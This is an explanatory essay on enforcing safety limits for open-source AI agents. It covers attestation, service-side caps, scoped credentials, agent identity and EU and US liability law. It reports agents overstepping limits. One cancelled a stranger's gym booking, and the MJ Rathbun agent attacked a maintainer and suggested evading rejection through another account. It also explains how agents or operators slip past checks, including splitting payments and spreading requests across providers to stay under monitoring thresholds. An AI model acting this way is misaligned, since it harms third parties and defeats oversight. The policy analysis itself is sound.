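Anthropic has tried to recognise official copies of Claude Code without secure hardware. After Claude Code's source code became readable in March 2026, developers who studied it reported that official copies add a computed value to their requests. Anthropic can use this value to judge whether a request came from the real Claude Code or a program imitating it. The purpose is probably at least partly commercial, since Anthropic sells subscriptions meant for its own applications.

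This is weaker than hardware attestation because the program produces the evidence about itself. Everything needed to compute the value must be on the user's machine, where the user can study it. In a TEE, the signing key stays out of the user's reach, and the platform measures the program before it starts. Anthropic's servers can check that the sender produced the right value, but not which code produced it.

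The check is still practical because it uses almost no resources and works on any laptop, and Anthropic can change it with each update. It probably deters people who would use an unofficial program only if it took no effort. But even a perfect version would only identify the program, so it would still pass the official Claude Code when a user has turned off permission prompts.

### When the operator has the hardware

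A TEE is supposed to withstand an owner who controls all the other software on the machine, but physical attacks are harder to stop. In 2025 researchers showed that people with physical access to a server could defeat TEE protections from Intel and AMD, and the companies replied that they had not designed the products to resist such attacks.

This matters less for an agent in a rented enclave, because the server is in Amazon's building and the operator can't open it. The verifier has to trust Amazon instead. Schnabl and colleagues suggest running the same audit on several manufacturers' hardware so people can choose which result to believe. They point out that this makes the score more reliable but puts secret data at more risk, since breaking any one of the systems would reveal it.

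When an agent runs on a home computer, the operator has physical access to the machine. A cautious verifier might therefore accept statements only from large cloud companies. To use the verifier's service, operators would then have to rent a server and give up one of the main attractions of OpenClaw, running the agent on their own machine.

### Shutting out modified software

Critics of trusted computing warned twenty years ago that companies would use attestation to exclude software they disliked. In 2023 a group of Google engineers proposed Web Environment Integrity, which gave those critics a new example. It would have let a website request a statement about a visitor's browser and device, signed by a third party such as the maker of the operating system. The engineers wanted to help websites detect bots, advertising fraud and cheating in games.

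Many people objected, as did Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser. They feared that websites would turn away unusual browsers and operating systems, and perhaps people who block advertisements. To prevent this, the engineers had considered having browsers withhold the statement on a small share of visits, so that a website that required it would lose some ordinary visitors. But a bot could then pretend to be one of those visitors, much the same problem that Homebrew faced with missing records. Google abandoned the proposal in November 2023.

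Services that deal with agents would also have to choose whether to accept messages without an attestation statement. If a mail company accepts them, an operator who has deleted the message cap can leave the statement out. If it refuses them, it shuts out every agent without suitable hardware, along with people who write their own emails, unless it can tell those people from agents. Attestation seems more practical for services built only for agents, which have no human visitors to turn away.

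Such a service could accept many forks as well as the official program, including the law firm's stricter version, but its list of acceptable measurements would be hard to keep up to date. Every new version of every fork has a new measurement, and someone has to decide whether to add it. A small project might wait weeks for a decision, while the service would probably add the official version on the day of its release. *Cove*, a paper on audits that use TEEs, describes a related problem: existing schemes each need their own protocol and have to establish trust again for every new configuration.

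Services could better ask for proof of one property and leave the rest of the agent alone. Proof-of-Guardrail comes close to this by measuring only the wrapper. The law firm could rewrite its prompts and add its own approval rules without changing the measurement, as long as the wrapper still worked with them. This answers much of the objection that attestation prevents people from modifying their software. It wouldn't satisfy Richard Stallman, who doesn't want computers to give others any such evidence. Services might also still demand an official program because that is less work for them, much as TP-Link blocked all third-party router firmware.

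A service could also make the property hard to avoid. In *Attestable Audits*, the model's owner sends its weights only to an enclave that has passed the check. A payment company could similarly send the credential for spending money only to a small attested program that enforces a daily limit. The operator could change everything else about the agent, but could spend from that account only through this program. The program would be like openpilot's separate safety board, except that the operator couldn't reprogram it without losing the credential.

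None of the studies described here tested such an arrangement, and it would have practical problems. The Nitro enclaves used in both prototypes have no permanent storage, so the program would need a reliable way to recover the day's spending total after a restart. An operator might also start several copies of the program, each with its own limit, unless the payment company counted them.

Signed builds and remote attestation make most sense for limits that no single service can enforce alone, such as a daily budget spread across several payment companies. A limit on how many messages an email account sends doesn't need them, because the mail company can count the messages itself.

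## Limits held by services outside the operator's machine

If a mail company accepts at most a hundred messages an hour from each account, it rejects the next one whether it came from the official OpenClaw, a fork with no message cap, or a person. The operator can edit the agent to attempt more, but the mail company controls the computer that accepts or rejects them.

The company can therefore make the kind of promise about every program that an agent's developer can't:

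*For every program R that the operator could run, this account never sends more than a hundred messages an hour.*

The operator can't make that false by writing a different R, but they can open a second account. Much of the weakness of outside limits comes from such workarounds.

### A $50 spending limit

Suppose an operator wants an agent to order household supplies but never spend more than $50 on a purchase. The quickest way to set this limit is to write it in the agent's instruction file. The model will probably follow the rule most of the time, but hidden instructions on a web page might cause it to break the rule, and the operator can delete the rule in a text editor.

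A check in the harness is stronger. The code refuses any payment above 50, even if the model makes a mistake, as long as every payment goes through the check. An agent that also has a browser and the card number could bypass the check by filling in a shop's payment form directly. An operator who wants to spend more can delete the check and rebuild the program.

The third option is a card with a $50 limit on each payment. When the agent tries to pay $80, the shop asks the card's issuer to approve the amount, and the issuer declines it even if the operator has rewritten the entire harness.

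| Where the rule is | What the operator must do to defeat it | How the agent might get past it alone |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction file | Delete a sentence | Ignore the sentence or edit the file |
| Harness code | Delete the check and rebuild | Pay by a route the check doesn't cover |
| Card issuer | Get the issuer to raise the limit, or give the agent another way to pay | Split the purchase into smaller payments |

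The card's limit on single payments does not stop ten payments of $45, which come to $450, so the issuer would also need to cap the daily total. An agent with a browser logged in to the card account might even be able to raise the limit.

An operator who holds a payment card account can raise its spending limit whenever they like, so the limit protects them from their agent but doesn't restrain them. If the operator's employer holds the account, the limit restrains both the operator and the agent. Third parties need limits that the operator has no authority to change.

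### What model providers can see and stop

The provider of a hosted model can refuse a request, look for patterns across many requests, and close the account. But a harmful step may look like routine work. Willison (2026) quotes an OpenClaw agent, running on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, that had found that an Australian gym's booking website didn't check who was cancelling a reservation. The agent tried cancelling the place of the first person on the waiting list. It worked, and the agent told its user that they had moved up from fourth to third.

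The model's training evidently didn't prevent this, and neither did any check on Anthropic's servers. The gym was better placed to stop it. If its server had let customers cancel only their own reservations, the attempt would have failed with any model and any harness.

Providers acted against open-source agents in 2026, but the best-documented case was about money. Anthropic sells Claude subscriptions at a flat monthly price, and many OpenClaw operators had connected their agents to one. An agent that works all day uses far more computing than a person who chats now and then. Hongkiat's *Anthropic Just Closed the OpenClaw Subscription Loophole* reports that Anthropic blocked some of the technical routes in January and changed its terms in February to allow login tokens from consumer subscriptions only in its own applications. Anthropic began enforcing the rule in April, starting with OpenClaw.

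Operators could still use Claude with OpenClaw if they bought extra usage or switched to an API key, which is billed by use, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic cuts off third-party tools like OpenClaw for Claude subscribers*. Anthropic cited unsustainable demand and gave affected subscribers a one-time credit worth a month's fee. The Next Web's *Anthropic cuts Claude subscribers off from OpenClaw in cost crackdown* (2026) reports that some users faced costs up to 50 times higher. OpenClaw's creator, Steinberger, who had by then joined Anthropic's competitor OpenAI, called the decision a betrayal of open-source developers.

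The rule applied to safe and unsafe copies alike. Operators lost the cheap access even if they had added stricter limits, and could carry on by paying more even if they had deleted every approval prompt. That spring, some subscribers to Google's AI plans also complained of losing access without warning after connecting OpenClaw, but their complaints don't show whether Google acted because of cost, security or something else.

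Safety enforcement has mostly responded to the content of requests. The filters that refused to help Hugging Face's investigators in July reacted to attack commands in the logs, and would presumably have reacted the same way to requests from any harness. There seems to be no public case from 2026 in which a provider closed an account because the operator had removed a safety limit from an open-source agent. A provider would usually be unable to tell, because it sees only the prompts, and a deleted approval check leaves no trace in them.

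### Websites and code hosts

The people who run a website or software project can require a person to review whatever an agent submits. Only maintainers could add code to Matplotlib, so they were able to keep out a change submitted by the agent MJ Rathbun. But the review didn't protect Scott Shambaugh, one of the maintainers, because the agent could attack him on its own blog without anyone's approval.

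A website can also ban an account, but a ban is less effective when new accounts are easy to get. The agent's GitHub account dated from 31 January 2026, so it had almost no history to lose. Longterm Wiki reports that the agent's article suggested getting around the rejection by closing the request and opening it again from a different account.

Services can make new accounts harder to open by requiring a phone number, a waiting period or a deposit. One reader of The Shamblog proposed that software projects charge agents $100 in Bitcoin for each submission. Another wondered whether a determined agent would extort the money from somebody. A project would also have to tell agents from people. If it charged only agents that identified themselves, the others would pose as people. Charging everyone would drive away students and volunteers.

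Removing an account can also destroy evidence. Shambaugh asked MJ Rathbun's operator to shut the agent down but asked GitHub not to delete its account, so that a public record would remain. A host can instead suspend the account and leave its past activity visible.

### Narrow credentials that expire

Banks, mail companies and cloud companies can restrict an agent through the credential they issue to it. Many use OAuth, a standard for giving a program limited access to an account. The operator logs in on the company's site and approves a list of permissions, such as reading mail but not deleting it. The company then issues a token, a string of characters that the agent presents with each request instead of the password. The company's server checks whether the token is still valid and covers the requested action.

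Many agents use much cruder credentials. *Back to the Future*, an August 2026 post from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), describes people giving agents their own passwords, or API keys that stay valid for a long time and give access to an entire service. Anyone who obtains such a key can use it, and people often leave keys unprotected in configuration files and logs. This is especially dangerous with a home agent that can read its operator's files.

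NIST recommends short-lived credentials that cover a narrow task and work with only one service. Rich Authorization Requests, an extension to OAuth, can describe a permission in more detail than a label such as "payments". With this extension, a bank might permit one payment of up to $50 to a named shop before Friday. Another OAuth extension requires the program to prove that it holds a private key, so a thief who copies only the token can't use it.

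These tools limit the damage from an agent that makes a mistake or is tricked by a malicious email. They restrict the operator less, because someone annoyed by a token that can't delete mail can give the agent their password instead. The mail company may then be unable to tell the agent from its owner. NIST acknowledges that companies have little control over the agents their customers bring, and concludes that the secure way to connect an agent will also have to be easy.

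To restrain the operator, a service has to apply the limit to the whole account, regardless of who is using it or which password they have. For example, a cloud company that limits how many servers an account can rent also limits how many copies of an agent the operator can start there.

### Identifying an agent

Account limits work better if a service can tell which agent it is dealing with and who is responsible for it. *Visibility into AI Agents* (2024) proposed unique identifiers that would link an action to an agent and to its user, developer and deployer (roughly, the operator). In *IDs for AI Systems* (2024), Chan and colleagues argued that each instance, or running copy, of an agent should have its own identifier. Two copies of the same agent can behave differently because their users gave them different instructions, or because an attacker has hijacked one of them. If both copies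 belong to the same person, a service can't tell them apart by an ordinary user account.

*Infrastructure for AI Agents* (2025) suggests that a service could use identifiers to block the one copy of an agent that is causing harm and leave the rest running. Identifiers could also help investigators when an agent has split a harmful task among sub-agents that each did an innocent-looking part. The paper warns that criminals might steal identifiers or use them to target particular people's agents.

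These limits work only if the agent appears under its own identity. Saxe, Lombardo and colleagues (2025) object that nobody can distinguish many agents' actions from their users' actions. They want an agent to show that it is acting on someone's behalf and what that person has allowed it to do. AWS, Amazon's cloud business, similarly advises customers to run agents under identities separate from those of people.

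A service can use an agent's identifier to find the operator, but not to check whether the agent's safety limits are still in place. If an OpenClaw operator registers an agent on Monday and deletes its message cap on Tuesday, the identifier stays the same. Remote attestation would reveal the change if it measured the part that had changed, but wouldn't by itself reveal who the operator was. A service would need both an identifier and attestation to learn who runs an agent and whether its limits have changed.

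### How an agent signs a web request

Web Bot Auth is the most developed technical proposal for recognising agents on the web. *HTTP Message Signatures for automated traffic* (Meunier and Major, 2026) describes how it works. Meunier and Major work at Cloudflare and Google, and their document is a draft from a working group of the Internet Engineering Task Force, which writes many of the internet's technical standards.

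The agent's operator creates a private key and publishes the matching public key at a web address. The agent adds to each request a signature, a description of what the signature covers and when it expires, and the address of the public key. The website fetches the key and checks the signature. It can then recognise later requests from the same source and use the key's address to limit, allow or block that source.

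Many websites identify an agent by the name it gives, which any program can copy, or by its internet address, which may belong to a cloud company with thousands of other customers. A signed request is much harder to fake. *web-bot-auth*, a guide to the protocol, reports that OpenAI signs the requests of its Operator agent and that Cloudflare, AWS and Vercel can check the signatures.

The draft requires a signature to cover the name of the website but not the page or the content of the message, so somebody who intercepts a signed request could attach its signature to a different request to the same site until the signature expires. Agents can choose to cover more of the request. Meunier and Major recommend that signatures last no more than 24 hours.

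A valid signature proves only that the sender holds a key published at a certain address, which is less than the identifier Chan and colleagues had in mind would prove. Meunier and Major write that it doesn't establish who operates the agent, whether the agent is benign or whether the request is authorised. An agent with a bad reputation can also drop its address and set up another. The protocol's designers didn't try to prevent this, because they meant it for "honest clients that want to be recognised across requests".

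That is a reasonable aim, and it could help the operator of a well-behaved fork, who could build a good record without anyone having to approve the code. A dishonest operator would not sign, so websites would face the same dilemma over unsigned requests as over missing attestation statements.

### NIST's work on agent identity

In *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, part of NIST's project on agent identity, Booth, Fisher and colleagues (2026) asked for comments in February on how existing standards such as OAuth could apply to agents. They chose to begin with businesses, which have more control over their agents and the systems those agents use. The first phase excludes "external agents from untrusted sources", such as an OpenClaw agent run by an anonymous stranger.

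NIST received more than 600 responses and published ten design principles in October. According to Biometric Update's *NIST sets 10 principles for AI agent identity and authorization*, every agent should have its own identity, traceable to whoever launched it. Its access should be minimal, temporary and easy to revoke, and it should leave a record of its actions that it can't alter. The principles cover consumers' agents as well as businesses', so the project has widened since February. NIST accepts that current technology doesn't fully meet all ten, and it hasn't yet published its practical guide to help organisations apply them.

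A company's IT department can refuse to connect an agent that has no identity, but nobody has that authority over the open internet. An operator who wants to stay anonymous will register only if the services they need require it, and each service risks losing customers if it requires registration before its competitors do.

### Switching providers and splitting the work

After Anthropic announced its restrictions on subscriptions, Hugging Face published *Liberate your OpenClaw* (2026), which gave OpenClaw users instructions for moving their agents to open models, either on a hosting company's servers or on their own hardware, and suggested asking a coding agent to help. These users had lost a cheap subscription, but an operator whose account a provider had closed for misuse could follow the same instructions. An operator who runs a model locally has no provider monitoring them and can also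 remove the model's refusals.

An operator can also avoid review by dividing requests among several providers. Suppose three providers each review any account that makes 150 requests in a day about one private individual. If an operator divides an agent's 400 daily requests evenly among them, each provider receives about 133 and none reviews the account. In general, if N requests are divided evenly among providers that each review an account at T requests, the operator avoids review by using more than N/T providers.

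Dividing the work by type can hide even more. One provider might receive only requests to search for a person's old posts while another receives only requests to improve an essay's style, so neither would see that the requests are part of a campaign against that person.

MJ Rathbun's operator said they rotated among several providers so that none would see everything the agent did. This is good evidence that splitting an agent's activity among providers is easy, since the operator did it as part of an experiment, apparently without planning an attack. It is weaker evidence that the splitting made the attack possible, because a single provider that saw everything might still have taken the agent for an outspoken blogger who wrote code.

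Providers could counter this by sharing what they see and linking it with a common identifier, but that would reduce everyone else's privacy. In *What Exactly Are We Identifying When We Identify an AI Agent?*, Flanagan (2026), a digital identity consultant, imagines a person who asks an agent for a cheap flight that suits a medical condition and gets them to a job interview without their employer finding out. The airline needs only some of those facts, but if services could link the agent's activity across sites, one of them might work out the rest. Flanagan also points out that a service can often check that an agent has permission to do something without learning who gave it.

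Outside limits protect third parties best when they are held by a service that the operator cannot easily replace. An operator who sends spam can change models, harnesses and outgoing mail companies in an afternoon, but the messages still have to pass the filters of the mail companies that the recipients chose. Similarly, the operator in the Matplotlib case needed approval from that project's maintainers and could not get it from another project.

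### Blocking harmless agents

A service that can't tell a dangerous modified agent from a harmless one may block both. This takes the service little effort, but it shuts out harmless forks such as the law firm's stricter version. It could also shut out a disabled person who uses an agent to get around badly designed websites, a use that Flanagan mentions.

Blocking by identity makes such mistakes more likely, because the software that made a request is a poor guide to whether the service should allow it. A rule about actions is usually fairer. The gym needed to stop customers from cancelling each other's places, and could have done that without banning OpenClaw. But such a rule wouldn't have caught MJ Rathbun's article.

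Services can also respond in ways that are easier to reverse than a ban. A code host that suspects an agent could first slow the account down, then hold its posts for review, and close the account only if the trouble continued. This would give the operator of a harmless fork time to object, but it would also give a harmful agent a little longer to act.

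## Legal duties of those who publish, modify and run agents

A court can make someone pay for harm an agent has already done, provided that they had a legal duty and the injured person can find them. An email provider can close the operator's account, but it can't make the operator pay.

Suppose Anna, a volunteer, publishes an agent that asks a human for approval before it operates any physical equipment. Ben publishes a fork without that limit. A storage company installs Ben's fork and connects it to the motorised gate of its yard. One evening the agent closes the gate on a visitor and breaks her arm.

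In the European Union, three laws matter most. The AI Act sets rules for those who supply and use AI systems. The Product Liability Directive lets people claim compensation for harm from a defective product without proving that the manufacturer was careless. The Cyber Resilience Act requires products that contain software to be secure against attackers.

The three laws take effect in stages, and the EU recently changed some of the dates. It published an amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, on 24 July 2026, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026). The Omnibus postponed the AI Act's rules for high-risk systems, mainly systems intended for listed sensitive uses, such as choosing job applicants, or built into certain regulated products. It did not postpone most of the transparency rules, according to *Digital Omnibus on Artificial Intelligence* by AKOS,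 a Slovenian regulator.

| Date | What begins to apply |
|---|---|
| 2 August 2026 | AI Act: transparency duties |
| 11 September 2026 | Cyber Resilience Act: duty to report exploited flaws and severe incidents |
| 2 December 2026 | AI Act: marking of AI-generated content, for systems on the market before August 2026 |
| 9 December 2026 | Product Liability Directive: products first supplied from this day on |
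| 2 December 2027 | AI Act: high-risk systems on the list of sensitive uses |
| 11 December 2027 | Cyber Resilience Act: most other duties |
| 2 August 2028 | AI Act: high-risk systems in regulated products |

### The volunteer who publishes the agent

The AI Act has no separate category for agents. The European Commission's *How are AI agents addressed within the AI Act?* says the Act's general definitions already cover them, though the Commission calls its thinking on agents preliminary. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (2026) adds that when an agent is built on another company's model, the agent and the model are regulated separately, and the agent's builder may be responsible for the agent while the model's provider is responsible for the model.

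The Act exempts AI systems released under free and open-source licences, according to the amended text in Eduverse's *Subject matter, scope, definitions, AI literacy*. Anna may still have duties, because the exemption doesn't cover high-risk systems, prohibited practices such as harmful manipulation, or systems that have transparency duties under Article 50.

Article 50 of the EU AI Act covers many agents. It requires providers to design systems intended to interact directly with people so that those people learn they are dealing with AI. Stephenson Harwood's *EU AI Act update* lists AI agents as an example of such systems. The duty does not apply where this is obvious, but Mishcon de Reya's *What the EU's final AI transparency guidelines mean for providers and deployers* describes that exception as limited. Kazeeva (2026), in *Perspectives for Open Source AI*, concludes that the exemption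 for open-source systems is "very limited in scope", which seems right for agents.

Anna may still fall outside the Act's definitions. A provider is someone who places a system on the market or puts it into service under their own name, even free of charge. Placing a system on the market means supplying it "in the course of a commercial activity", and a hobby project is not a commercial activity. Putting a system into service includes supplying it directly to a user for first use, and the Eduverse text doesn't say that this supply must be commercial. A regulator could perhaps argue that offering a free download counts as putting the system into service.

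If Anna does have the duty, the Act requires her to write a built-in limit that makes her agent announce that it is an AI. Ben can delete that limit as easily as he deleted the question about equipment.

Anna's liability for compensation is clearer. The European Union's Product Liability Directive, *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), treats software as a product but doesn't apply to free and open-source software developed or supplied outside a commercial activity. Anna would lose this exemption if she charged for the agent or required users to provide personal data for purposes other than improving the software's security, compatibility or interoperability.

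The European Union also classes "the mere source code of software" as information, which is not a product, in the directive's preamble. This distinction is hard to apply to agents because many are written in languages that a computer runs more or less directly from readable text. The source code and the working program can therefore be nearly the same file.

Duties under the Cyber Resilience Act also depend on whether software is supplied commercially. Orrick's *EU Cyber Resilience Act* (2026), a summary of guidance that the Commission adopted in July, reports that open-source software supplied at no charge generally doesn't count as being on the market. A donation link doesn't change this, even if donations exceed costs, unless a donation is in effect the price of access. People who contribute code but don't control releases have no responsibility under the Act.

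An organisation can have duties that Anna doesn't. The European Union's *Cyber Resilience Act* (2024) created the role of open-source software steward for organisations that give sustained support to free software intended for commercial use. The OpenClaw Foundation plausibly qualifies, since it develops the program and companies such as Kilo build products on it. A steward must have a cybersecurity policy, cooperate with regulators and report flaws that attackers are exploiting. The European Commission notes that stewards can't be fined for breaking these rules.

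Manufacturers' reporting duties began on 11 September 2026, and Jones Day's *EU Cyber Resilience Act* (2026) describes a 24-hour deadline. The regulation's preamble gives the September date for reporting in general, with no separate start date for stewards, so a cautious foundation would already be reporting.

The new US state laws on advanced AI are unlikely to affect Anna. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, passed in 2025, covers developers who train models with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, and its heaviest duties apply only to those with revenue above $500 million. New York's RAISE Act is also aimed at developers of the largest models. Neither law covers someone who publishes a harness but doesn't train a model.

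A US law against publishing Ben's fork would also raise a constitutional problem. In Junger v. Daley (2000), a federal appeals court held that the First Amendment protects source code because programmers use it to exchange ideas. A year later, in Universal City Studios v. Corley, another appeals court agreed that code is speech but upheld an order against posting a program that unlocked DVDs, because the order targeted what the program did. A ban on publishing agents without safety limits might survive on the same reasoning, but the government would have to defend it, and a rule about running such agents would be easier to defend.

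### The person who publishes the fork

Although Ben has made the agent more dangerous, EU law treats him more strictly than Anna mainly if he makes money from the fork.

Under Article 25 of the AI Act, anyone who substantially modifies a high-risk system, or changes a system's purpose in a way that makes it high-risk, takes over the provider's duties. The Act defines a substantial modification as a change that the original provider's conformity assessment (the official check that a system meets the rules) did not foresee, and that affects compliance or alters the intended purpose. A typical hobby agent has never been assessed, so there is no assessment to compare Ben's fork with.

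Deleting an approval prompt would probably count as a substantial modification if the agent had gone through an assessment. High-risk systems must have human oversight, as Arthur Cox's *EU AI Act Commission Draft Guidelines High Risk AI Systems* notes, and the prompt may be how the agent meets that requirement. The Commission plans guidelines on substantial modification and on who is responsible along the chain of suppliers, according to *Supporting the implementation of the AI Act with clear guidelines*.

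The liability directive has a similar rule. Anyone who substantially modifies a product outside the manufacturer's control, and then supplies it commercially or puts it into service, counts as its manufacturer. If product-safety law doesn't already define what is substantial, the European Union sets a test with two parts:

- The change alters the product's original performance, purpose or type, and the manufacturer's initial risk assessment did not foresee it.
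- The change creates a new hazard, alters the nature of the hazard or raises the level of risk.

Ben's edit easily meets the second part. The first is less certain, because some agent developers, including OpenClaw's, expect operators to remove limits. If Anna stated that expectation in her risk assessment, Ben could argue that she foresaw his change. A court might still treat him as a manufacturer because he developed the fork or put his name on it, but only if he supplied it commercially.

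An open licence could also expose a commercial developer to liability. Suppose a company, rather than Anna, had published the original agent. Normally it could defend itself by showing that the agent was safe when it left the company and that Ben introduced the defect. But that defence isn't available for a substantial modification within the manufacturer's control, which includes modifications by others that the manufacturer "authorises or consents to". The MIT licence gives everyone permission to modify the program, so Ben's change might fall within the company's control.

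Read literally, this could make a company responsible for every fork of its software, though courts will probably want a closer connection than a general licence. The European Union supports a narrower reading in the preamble, where it writes on a related question that a manufacturer doesn't consent to the addition of a component merely by making it technically possible or by not prohibiting it. But a licence that expressly permits modification goes further than not prohibiting it, so a company that publishes an agent would want a lawyer's opinion.

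The Cyber Resilience Act has a parallel rule. A person who substantially modifies a product and makes it available commercially takes on a manufacturer's duties for the changed part, or for the whole product if the change affects its overall security. But the European Union wrote this regulation to keep attackers out of products. Removing a cap on messages to strangers would bother far more people than removing a check that stops a hijacked agent from opening the gate, but it might not raise the cybersecurity risk, as removing the check would.

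If Ben sells his fork for €1, he may owe the visitor compensation and have to provide security fixes for years. If he gives the same fork away, he probably has neither duty, although more people are likely to use it. Lawmakers made this distinction to avoid discouraging the volunteers whose code much other software depends on. It makes sense for ordinary software, where a free program mostly puts its own users at risk, but it works less well when the free version endangers people who never installed it.

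### The company that runs the fork

The AI Act defines a deployer as a person or organisation that uses an AI system under its own authority. The storage company is a deployer of Ben's fork. A person who runs an agent at home for private purposes is not a deployer, because the Eduverse text excludes personal, non-professional use. That exclusion might have covered MJ Rathbun's operator, who called the project a social experiment.

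Most of a deployer's duties concern high-risk systems. Article 26 requires deployers to follow the provider's instructions for these systems, assign trained people to oversee them, monitor them and keep their logs. Opening and closing a yard gate is not on the Act's list of sensitive uses, but an agent used to stop the gate when someone is in the way might still be high-risk, because the category can also include safety components.

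A system's classification depends largely on the purpose its provider intends, and Arthur Cox reports that the draft guidelines assess complex and agentic systems as a whole. This suits systems sold for a particular job better than it suits OpenClaw, which people can use for almost anything. A company that used such an agent to rank job applicants would presumably change the agent's intended purpose, and could become the provider of a high-risk system without writing any code.

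The company could also become a provider by developing its own version. Under the Act, anyone who develops a system and puts it into service under their own name, even for their own use, is a provider. If the company had deleted Anna's limit itself, it might have to meet both sets of duties, to the extent that any applied to a gate.

The liability directive doesn't clearly apply to the company, because it is aimed at those who make and supply products rather than those who use them. But it also covers someone who makes a product for their own use and first uses it commercially, so the visitor could argue that the company made a new product by combining the fork with a gate. Her argument would be stronger if the company had removed the limit, and stronger still against a gate manufacturer that sold gates with the fork installed. According to the preamble, such a manufacturer can be liable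 for defects in free software that it builds into its product, while the volunteer who wrote the software is not.

Otherwise she would have to rely on ordinary national law, which the European Union left in place. In most countries she would need to show that the company had been careless. The same is true in the United States, where a negligence claim requires a duty to take reasonable care, a failure to take it, and an injury caused by that failure.

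American judges sometimes explain reasonable care with a formula from United States v. Carroll Towing, a 1947 case about a barge that broke loose. Leaving out a precaution is careless if

B < P × L,

where B is the cost of the precaution, P the probability of the harm it would prevent and L the size of that harm. Suppose asking a human before each gate movement costs $500 a year in staff time and removes a 1% yearly chance of a $200,000 injury. The expected harm is $2,000, so the company should have kept the prompt. These numbers are invented, but they show how Anna's limit can help the visitor after Ben has deleted it. Her published version is evidence that the precaution existed and cost little.

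Criminal law is less helpful when an agent acts without instructions. The US Computer Fraud and Abuse Act punishes people who intentionally access a computer without authorisation. An operator who tells an agent to break into a neighbour's computer risks prosecution, whether or not the harness had limits. An OpenClaw user in Australia wanted only a better place on a gym's waiting list, but the agent cancelled a stranger's place. In a similar US case, a prosecutor would have to prove that the user intended the unauthorised access.

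Some laws also limit what the government may require of operators. Montana's Right to Compute Act, passed in 2025, allows the state to restrict the private use of computers for lawful purposes only if the restriction is narrowly tailored to a compelling public interest. A state rule requiring every home operator to keep an agent's published limits would have to meet that standard. The Act restricts the government, so it wouldn't stop the visitor from suing.

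### What the injured person can recover

The liability directive covers injuries such as the visitor's broken arm, as well as medically recognised psychological harm, damage to property not used solely for work, and the loss of data not used for work. If an agent wiped a neighbour's family photographs, the neighbour could claim the cost of restoring them.

The European Union's product liability law doesn't cover most of what MJ Rathbun's article did to Scott Shambaugh. The law excludes purely financial loss and invasions of privacy unless they come with one of the kinds of harm it lists, and damage to a reputation isn't on the list. Someone in his position would have to sue for defamation and would need the name of a person to sue. Many of the limits that protect third parties, such as message caps and disclosure rules, guard against harms like these.

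Where the directive applies, it helps people who can't inspect the software. A court can order the defendant to disclose evidence, and must presume that the product was defective if the defendant refuses. If technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, the visitor only has to show that a defect was likely, or that it was a likely cause of her injury. She doesn't have to explain how the AI works. The defendant may try to rebut these presumptions, but can't use a contract term to avoid liability.

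These rights take effect only when each country passes them into its own law. The deadline is 9 December 2026, and in June only about a third of member states had published draft bills, according to Jones Day's *The Revised EU Product Liability Directive* (2026). LexBlog's *EU Member States Begin Rolling Out New Product Liability Rules* (2025), which tracks national progress and was last updated in August, predicts that the new rules will lead to more claims. If the visitor's country is late, she generally can't rely on the directive itself against a private company. Agents first supplied before the December date stay under the older rules unless someone substantially modifies them afterwards.

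### Licences that forbid harmful uses

Anna might try to restrain Ben herself by choosing a licence that forbids removing the limit or using the agent for harm. The research project BigScience did something similar in 2022 when it released its language model BLOOM under a Responsible AI Licence, which lists forbidden uses and requires anyone who redistributes the model to include the list.

Such a licence is not open source in the usual sense. The most widely accepted definition, from the Open Source Initiative, doesn't allow a licence to discriminate against people, groups or fields of work, including harmful ones. This rule helps people tell what they may use a typical program for, which would be hard if each of its hundreds of components had its own list of forbidden uses.

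Anna could also lose some of her legal protection if her licence forbids removing the limit. The EU's exemptions are for free and open-source software, which the Cyber Resilience Act defines as software whose licence lets people freely use, modify and redistribute it. Such a licence doesn't seem to meet that definition. Kazeeva complains that the AI Act doesn't precisely define open source for AI systems and so encourages "openish" ones, whose publishers claim the benefits of openness while keeping some control. Anna would have a better reason than most for restricting her licence, but she could have more legal duties than if she had let everyone remove the limit.

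Enforcing the licence would also be difficult. Anna would first have to find out that someone had broken it, which she couldn't do if an operator edited the agent privately. She would then have to identify the person and sue, perhaps in another country. US courts have been willing to enforce open-source licences through copyright since Jacobsen v. Katzer, a 2008 case about model-train software, so a claim could succeed. But Anna, not the visitor, would normally have to bring it, and a volunteer has little reason to spend thousands on a lawsuit over a stranger's injury. If many people had contributed code, she might need their agreement to change the licence. Ben could also avoid the new terms by forking the last version released under the old ones.

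A restrictive licence might still be useful to a company that already checks who its customers are and can cut them off.

### Making the operator pay

Holding operators liable has an advantage over restricting the code, because Anna and Ben can still publish what they like and operators can still change their agents without asking anyone. Liability falls on the person who chose to connect a risky agent to something that could hurt people. That person also knows more than Anna could about where the agent is running.

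It works well against the storage company, which has an address, assets and probably insurance. It works badly against an operator who is anonymous, poor or abroad. If q is the chance that the victim can identify the operator and win, H the harm and A the amount the operator is able to pay, the victim can expect to recover about

q × min(H, A),

ignoring legal costs. The table gives some invented figures for a harm of €100,000.

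| Operator | Chance of a successful claim | Able to pay | Expected compensation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Established company | 80% | €500,000 | €80,000 |
| Anonymous hobbyist | 10% | €5,000 | €500 |
| Anonymous hobbyist with €100,000 of insurance | 10% | €100,000 | €10,000 |
| Registered hobbyist without insurance | 80% | €5,000 | €4,000 |
| Registered hobbyist with €100,000 of insurance | 80% | €100,000 | €80,000 |

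The hobbyist has hardly any financial reason to be careful, because the expected payment is 0.5% of the harm. Insurance or registration alone helps a little, but the victim recovers most of the loss only when the operator has both.

The European Parliament proposed in a 2020 resolution that operators of high-risk AI systems be liable without proof of fault and be required to insure against that liability. The Commission later proposed a narrower AI liability directive but withdrew it in 2025. The legal scholar Gabriel Weil has also argued for compulsory insurance, along with punitive damages for conduct that risks a disaster too large for anyone to compensate.

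An insurer could charge less to operators who keep an agent's limits, and might ask for attestation as proof. That would give operators a reason to keep the limits while leaving them free to make changes. But insurers set prices from past claims, and nobody has reliable figures on how often edited agents cause harm, so early premiums would be largely guesswork. Requiring all operators to buy insurance would also charge people whose agents only sort their own mail. It would be fairer to require insurance only for agents that control machinery, spend other people's money or write to large numbers of strangers.

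Under the proposal in *Law at the Speed of AI*, businesses would turn away unregistered agents. They could also ask for proof of insurance. This would do little about an agent like MJ Rathbun, which needed only a code-hosting account and a blog. Compulsory registration would also make life harder for people with good reasons to stay anonymous, such as an activist who uses an agent to publish under a repressive government.

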